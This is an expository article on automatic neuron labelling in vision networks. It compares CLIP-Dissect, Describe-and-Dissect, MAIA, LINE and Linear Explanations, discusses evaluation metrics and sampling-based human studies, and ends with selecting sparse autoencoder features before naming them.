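
Next, the program runs the same photographs through the network and averages each neuron's activation map, so each neuron has one value per photograph. It then looks for the word whose column best matches those values. With invented numbers:

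| Photograph | Neuron's response | "bed" | "room" | "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 9 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Hotel room | 7 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Ski slope | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

"Bed" matches best, because "room" also suits the kitchen, to which the neuron hardly responds.

The labels depend heavily on how the program compares the columns. In a test with known answers, a simple comparison of whole columns (cosine similarity) found the right label for 15.9% of neurons. The formula that Oikarinen and Weng chose found it for 95.0%. It uses only the 100 photographs that activate the neuron most. The program turns each row of the matrix into probabilities, where p(t | x) is the probability that word t describes photograph x, and calculates

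score(t) = Σ log[1 − m(x)(1 − p(t | x))] − log p(t).

Here m(x) is the confidence that photograph x shows what the neuron responds to. It falls from 0.998 for the photograph that activates the neuron most strongly to 0.97 for the hundredth. The last term penalises words that suit many neurons in the layer, much as MILAN's formula penalises generic phrases.

Because m(x) is less than 1, one odd photograph cannot rule out a good word. Suppose a neuron has four exemplar images. "Bed" has a probability of 0.9 for three of them and 0.0001 for the fourth, while "room" has 0.1 for all four. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.00007 for "bed" and 0.0001 for "room", so the vaguer word scores higher. With m(x) = 0.97, the products become 0.022 for "bed" and 0.0003 for "room". But the formula also brings back the weakness of exemplar images, since the kitchen in the table would no longer count against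 "room".

CLIP-Dissect labelled 3,904 neurons across five layers of a ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds on one graphics processor. MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours. At the rates paid for MILANNOTATIONS, three human descriptions of each neuron would cost about $940 and take 98 hours. CLIP-Dissect still depends on human labour, because people wrote the captions CLIP learned from, but nobody has to repeat that work for a new network.

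This speed makes it practical to label a network repeatedly. Labelling the same neurons at 20 points during training would take about 77 minutes, compared with 1,950 hours by hand. Concept-Monitor labels neurons throughout training, and Khan and colleagues used it to reward networks for covering more concepts.

### Where single words fail

The 95% accuracy was measured on the output layer, where each neuron stands for a known category, and the program had to choose from ImageNet's 1,000 category names. For a neuron inside the network, those names may not include a correct one. CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection were also compared on the output layer of a scene classifier, with both choosing from Broden's concepts. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the neurons correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection used the outlines.

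Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators judge whether the labels for neurons inside two networks matched the ten images that most strongly activated each neuron. The average score was 0.66, with "yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68% of the neurons and opposite answers for only 2%. Crowd workers later rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average. They rated randomly chosen words 2.61, so a rating slightly above the middle of the scale is weak evidence that a label is right.

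CLIP-Dissect makes some mistakes because CLIP matches whole pictures to text. It labelled one early neuron "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. Human labellers made the second mistake too. CLIP-Dissect completely missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds.

CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron a word, even when no word fits. Oikarinen and Weng therefore set a minimum score, chosen so that evaluators gave labels above it an average rating of 0.75. About 78% of the neurons in a ResNet-50 and 70% in a ResNet-18 passed. These figures are close to the 76% of neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer for which people had found acceptable descriptions, though the networks and criteria differ. The cut-off is only a rough guide, because labels below it still had an average rating of 0.53.

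### Phrases, generated pictures and agents

One word is not enough to describe some neurons. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* introduced Describe-and-Dissect, a method that labels neurons with phrases. It adds close-up crops of the active regions to the exemplar images, captions each image, and uses a language model to condense the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten pictures of each candidate. The method picks a label based on how strongly these pictures activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the exemplars.

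If all of a neuron's exemplar images happen to show dogs on grass, generating separate pictures of dogs and of grass may reveal which of the two the neuron responds to. In practice, this step raised the average human rating only from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* reports that crowd workers comparing four labels for each ResNet-50 neuron preferred the full method's label 51% of the time, CLIP-Dissect's 23%, and those of MILAN and Network Dissection 13% each. However, the workers saw only the ten images that activated each neuron most strongly.

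MAIA, from 2024, is an agent: a language model that runs its own experiments. It can inspect exemplar images, generate new pictures or edit existing ones, and check how the neuron responds. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, compared it with other methods and recorded what it cost. The table scales the costs to the 2,048 neurons in the last group of layers of a ResNet-50, with machine times for a single graphics processor:

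| Labeller | Time | Fees or wages |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 5 minutes | – |
| MILAN | 1 hour | – |
| Describe-and-Dissect, with a free language model | 55 hours | – |
| MAIA | 255 hours | about $1,330 |
| Three crowd workers per neuron | 51 hours of work | about $490 |

MAIA cost about 65 cents per neuron here and $1.16 in a vision transformer, including retries on neurons for which it had produced no description. Three human descriptions cost 24 cents. An agent that experiments can therefore cost more than the people it replaces, although MAIA's prices are for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. MAIA can also test its ideas on new pictures, which the crowd workers could not do.

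*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It starts with ten ImageNet category names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five picked at random. A small language model receives the scores so far and proposes a new label. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average response to them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general label based on the three that scored highest. For one neuron, the loop started with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and reached "weightlifting". The more general label, "table-based exercise", scored lower, so the loop kept "weightlifting".

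The new labels scored higher than the starting labels for only about a quarter of the neurons. For the rest, an ImageNet category name still scored highest, which may partly be because the loop ran for so few rounds. Doubling the number of rounds brought further improvements, mostly before the fifteenth round. Poor starting labels can also keep the search from finding a good label. LINE did badly on a neuron associated with graduation clothes, apparently because none of its starting labels were related to them.

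### The same neuron with different photographs

Automatic labelling avoids differences between hurried workers, but its labels still depend on the probing images. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced ImageNet's photographs with Broden's, CLIP-Dissect's accuracy on the output layer fell from 95.0% to 70.5%. With the tiny photographs of CIFAR-100, it fell to 46.2%, so at least 488 of the 1,000 output neurons went from a right label to a wrong one, although the network and the list of possible labels had not changed.

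CLIP-Dissect worked surprisingly well even when the images did not include the concept a neuron responds to. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but with its images CLIP-Dissect still identified 46 of 118 neurons for dog breeds and 22 of 59 for bird species, including the correct kind of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could not do this, because a concept that never appears in the images always has an IoU of zero.

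Labels can also mislead when the set of probing photographs is too broad. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* describes labelling the neurons of a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite photographs into ten kinds of land cover. The probing images included ImageNet and Broden as well as satellite photographs. In the last group of layers, the most common label was "fishing", given to 42% of the neurons. Removing all of these neurons did not change accuracy on any kind of land cover, to two decimal places. The most likely explanation is that they never respond to satellite photographs, so their labels describe pictures the classifier will never have to sort.

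Removing the 30% of neurons labelled "pink" or "purple" lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%. These neurons mattered as a group, but removing 600 other active neurons might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount. In this network, the labels alone would not have shown which neurons were necessary for accurate classification.

### Perfect scores for wrong labels

Researchers need a way to score labels before they can say which method is best, and many common scores favour wrong ones. Take the imaginary pet neuron again, and suppose it responds to exactly 100 of 50,000 photographs, all of them showing pets. "Dog" fits half of these photographs. "Animal" fits all of them and 100 others:

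| Score | "dog" | "pet" (correct) | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating photographs that fit the label | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of fitting photographs that activate the neuron | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Share of all photographs on which label and neuron agree | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The right label, "pet", ties with "animal" on the first score and with "dog" on the second. All the labels get nearly the same third score, because they are all right about the 49,800 photographs without animals. Only on IoU does "pet" score clearly higher than the other labels.

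In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 scores used to judge neuron labels. They took correct labels and either unmarked half of the images marked as fitting or doubled their number by marking random ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. Only five of the scores passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and two others that penalise both kinds of error. Most of the failures came from rare concepts, for which a label can be badly wrong and still agree with the neuron on nearly every image.

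Asking people whether a label fits a neuron's exemplar images measures the quantity in the first row of the table. The 2015 crowd study called this quantity precision, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall. Most human evaluations of labels since 2015 have used such ratings.

Tests with generated pictures, by contrast, favour labels that are too narrow. CoSy, a 2024 benchmark, uses an image generator to make pictures from the label, then checks whether they activate the neuron more than control images do. Pictures of dogs would activate the pet neuron, so "dog" would score well. The generator makes pictures of cats only if the label mentions them, so the test cannot reveal that "dog" is too narrow.

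LINE scored 0.95 on CoSy, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. This score is the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the neuron more than a control image does. LINE has an advantage because it chooses labels by generating pictures with the same image generator that CoSy uses. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its score fell but remained higher than the other two.

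They also measured how strongly neurons' responses to real photographs correlated with the estimated fit of the labels. LINE again had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, compared with 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. With a correlation this low, a label predicts almost none of the variation in a neuron's responses.

### Checking a label on 180 photographs

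Correlation passes both sanity checks, but measuring it exactly requires people to decide whether the label fits each photograph. Having three raters judge each of 50,000 photographs would cost about $600 per label. The human study in *Beyond Top Activations* reduced this to $2.16 by using 180 photographs per label.

If 50 of the 50,000 photographs show monarch butterflies, a random sample of 180 will include none of them about five times out of six. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate which photographs fit the label. They chose about 80% of the sample from photographs that would strongly affect the correlation, such as those that probably fit the label and also activate the neuron. They drew the rest at random in case SigLIP was wrong.

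A sample with so many butterflies would exaggerate how common they are, so each photograph gets a weight to correct for this. A photograph that is 50 times as likely to appear as it would be in a random sample counts one fiftieth as much. On average, the weighted results match what raters would have found by looking at every photograph. This sampling cut the number of photographs needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13.

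The second problem was the raters, who gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time in a trial with known answers. For the monarch butterflies, a single rater who judged all 50,000 photographs would correctly say yes to about 38 of them and wrongly say yes to more than 11,000. The researchers therefore treated each answer as evidence, not as fact. If π is the probability, before anyone answers, that the label fits a photograph, and k of m raters say yes, the probability becomes

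π × 0.77ᵏ × 0.23ᵐ⁻ᵏ ÷ [π × 0.77ᵏ × 0.23ᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π) × 0.23ᵏ × 0.77ᵐ⁻ᵏ].

For a rare concept with a prior probability of π = 0.05, two yes votes out of three raise the probability that a photograph matches to only 15%, though a majority vote would count it as a match. Three yes votes raise it to 66%. If SigLIP's estimate before the votes were 90%, two yes votes out of three would raise it to 97%. Combining answers this way cut the number of ratings needed to about a third.

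Together, the two techniques cut the study's cost for 1,000 labels by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. Checking one label thoroughly still costs nine times as much as collecting three crowd workers' descriptions of a neuron.

People also still disagree with one another. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a kappa of 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the transformer labels, even though raters only had to say whether a label fitted a picture. In the trial with clear concepts, crowd workers reached 0.40 and three of the researchers reached 0.77. Careless work therefore explains part of the disagreement, but bad labels must add to it, because nobody can say which photographs fit "Undetermined Selectivity", a label that MAIA produced.

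### Which method did best

The study compared five methods on 100 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Two of them are new here. INVERT chooses among the names of a dataset's categories and broader groups of them. Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but could use only one concept in this test. The table gives the average correlation when the starting probability π was the same for every photograph, and when SigLIP supplied it:

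| Method | ResNet-50, same π | ResNet-50, π from SigLIP | Transformer, same π | Transformer, π from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers suggest that this is because it is the only method that tries to match a neuron's whole range of responses, not just the strongest. But the version they tested also learns its labels from SigLIP, which gives it an advantage when SigLIP influences the scoring. When SigLIP had no influence, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network, although its lead over the other three methods was. Linear Explanations also chose its labels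 using the same ImageNet photographs on which the study tested them, but this probably helped only a little because there were so many photographs and each label had only one concept.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier, smaller version of the study, with half as many photographs per label. Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect again came first and second overall, but the other three methods finished in a different order. There is good evidence that these two methods are at least as good as the more elaborate ones on this measure, but little evidence about how the other three rank.

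Describe-and-Dissect beat the other methods by a wide margin when people saw only exemplar images. Across all photographs, it only matched CLIP-Dissect on the ResNet-50 and did worse on the transformer. Its labels often describe the strongest images too precisely and leave out weaker responses. MAIA had the same problem, and its labels also varied more in quality. It gave one neuron the good label "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but an agent that sometimes fails completely can have a low average even if some of its labels are excellent.

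The scores are low for every method. Even a correlation of 0.245 means that a label accounts for only 6% of the variation in a neuron's responses. One neuron in the ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates, which a single word cannot describe well. In an automatic test, allowing Linear Explanations several concepts per neuron raised its average score from 0.24 to 0.38 on the ResNet-50. Some transformer neurons needed only one concept. For example, the label for a neuron that responds to mountain goats had a correlation above 0.5.

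The size of a correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it, so correlations from different papers are not directly comparable. CLIP-Dissect's labels for this layer of a ResNet-50 have an average correlation of 0.190 in the automatic test in *Beyond Top Activations* but 0.033 in *LINE*, and CLIP-Dissect beats Describe-and-Dissect in only one of the two papers.

SigLIP can also replace the raters. In the trial with known answers, it was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label would have been without its help. The researchers recommend relying on it alone when there is money for fewer than 100 ratings per label. But SigLIP works much like CLIP, so it may get the same concepts wrong as the methods it is used to evaluate. For 217 of the ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons, it was barely better than chance at recognising the concept, and using it to choose the photographs was hardly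 better than choosing them at random.

### Naming only the features that matter

Sparse autoencoders multiply the labelling work. Those for language models can have millions of features, far too many to interpret by hand, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out. Labelling a million image features would cost $240,000 with three human descriptions per feature, and at least $650,000 with MAIA. CLIP-Dissect could label them in about 16 hours at the speed it achieved on the ResNet-50, but checking each label on 180 photographs would cost over $2 million.

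Another approach is to find which features a task needs before naming any. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", and all the features of a sparse autoencoder. They build a simpler classifier one feature at a time, each time adding the feature that best accounts for its remaining differences from the teacher. On six image datasets and two text datasets, this kept accuracy close to the teacher's with far fewer features than earlier methods of this kind.

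That leaves a few dozen features to name, so an agent like MAIA can test each one with generated or edited pictures. Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person check the names. The person should also check how the classifier uses each feature, since a correctly named feature may be a misleading clue that happens to work on the training photographs.
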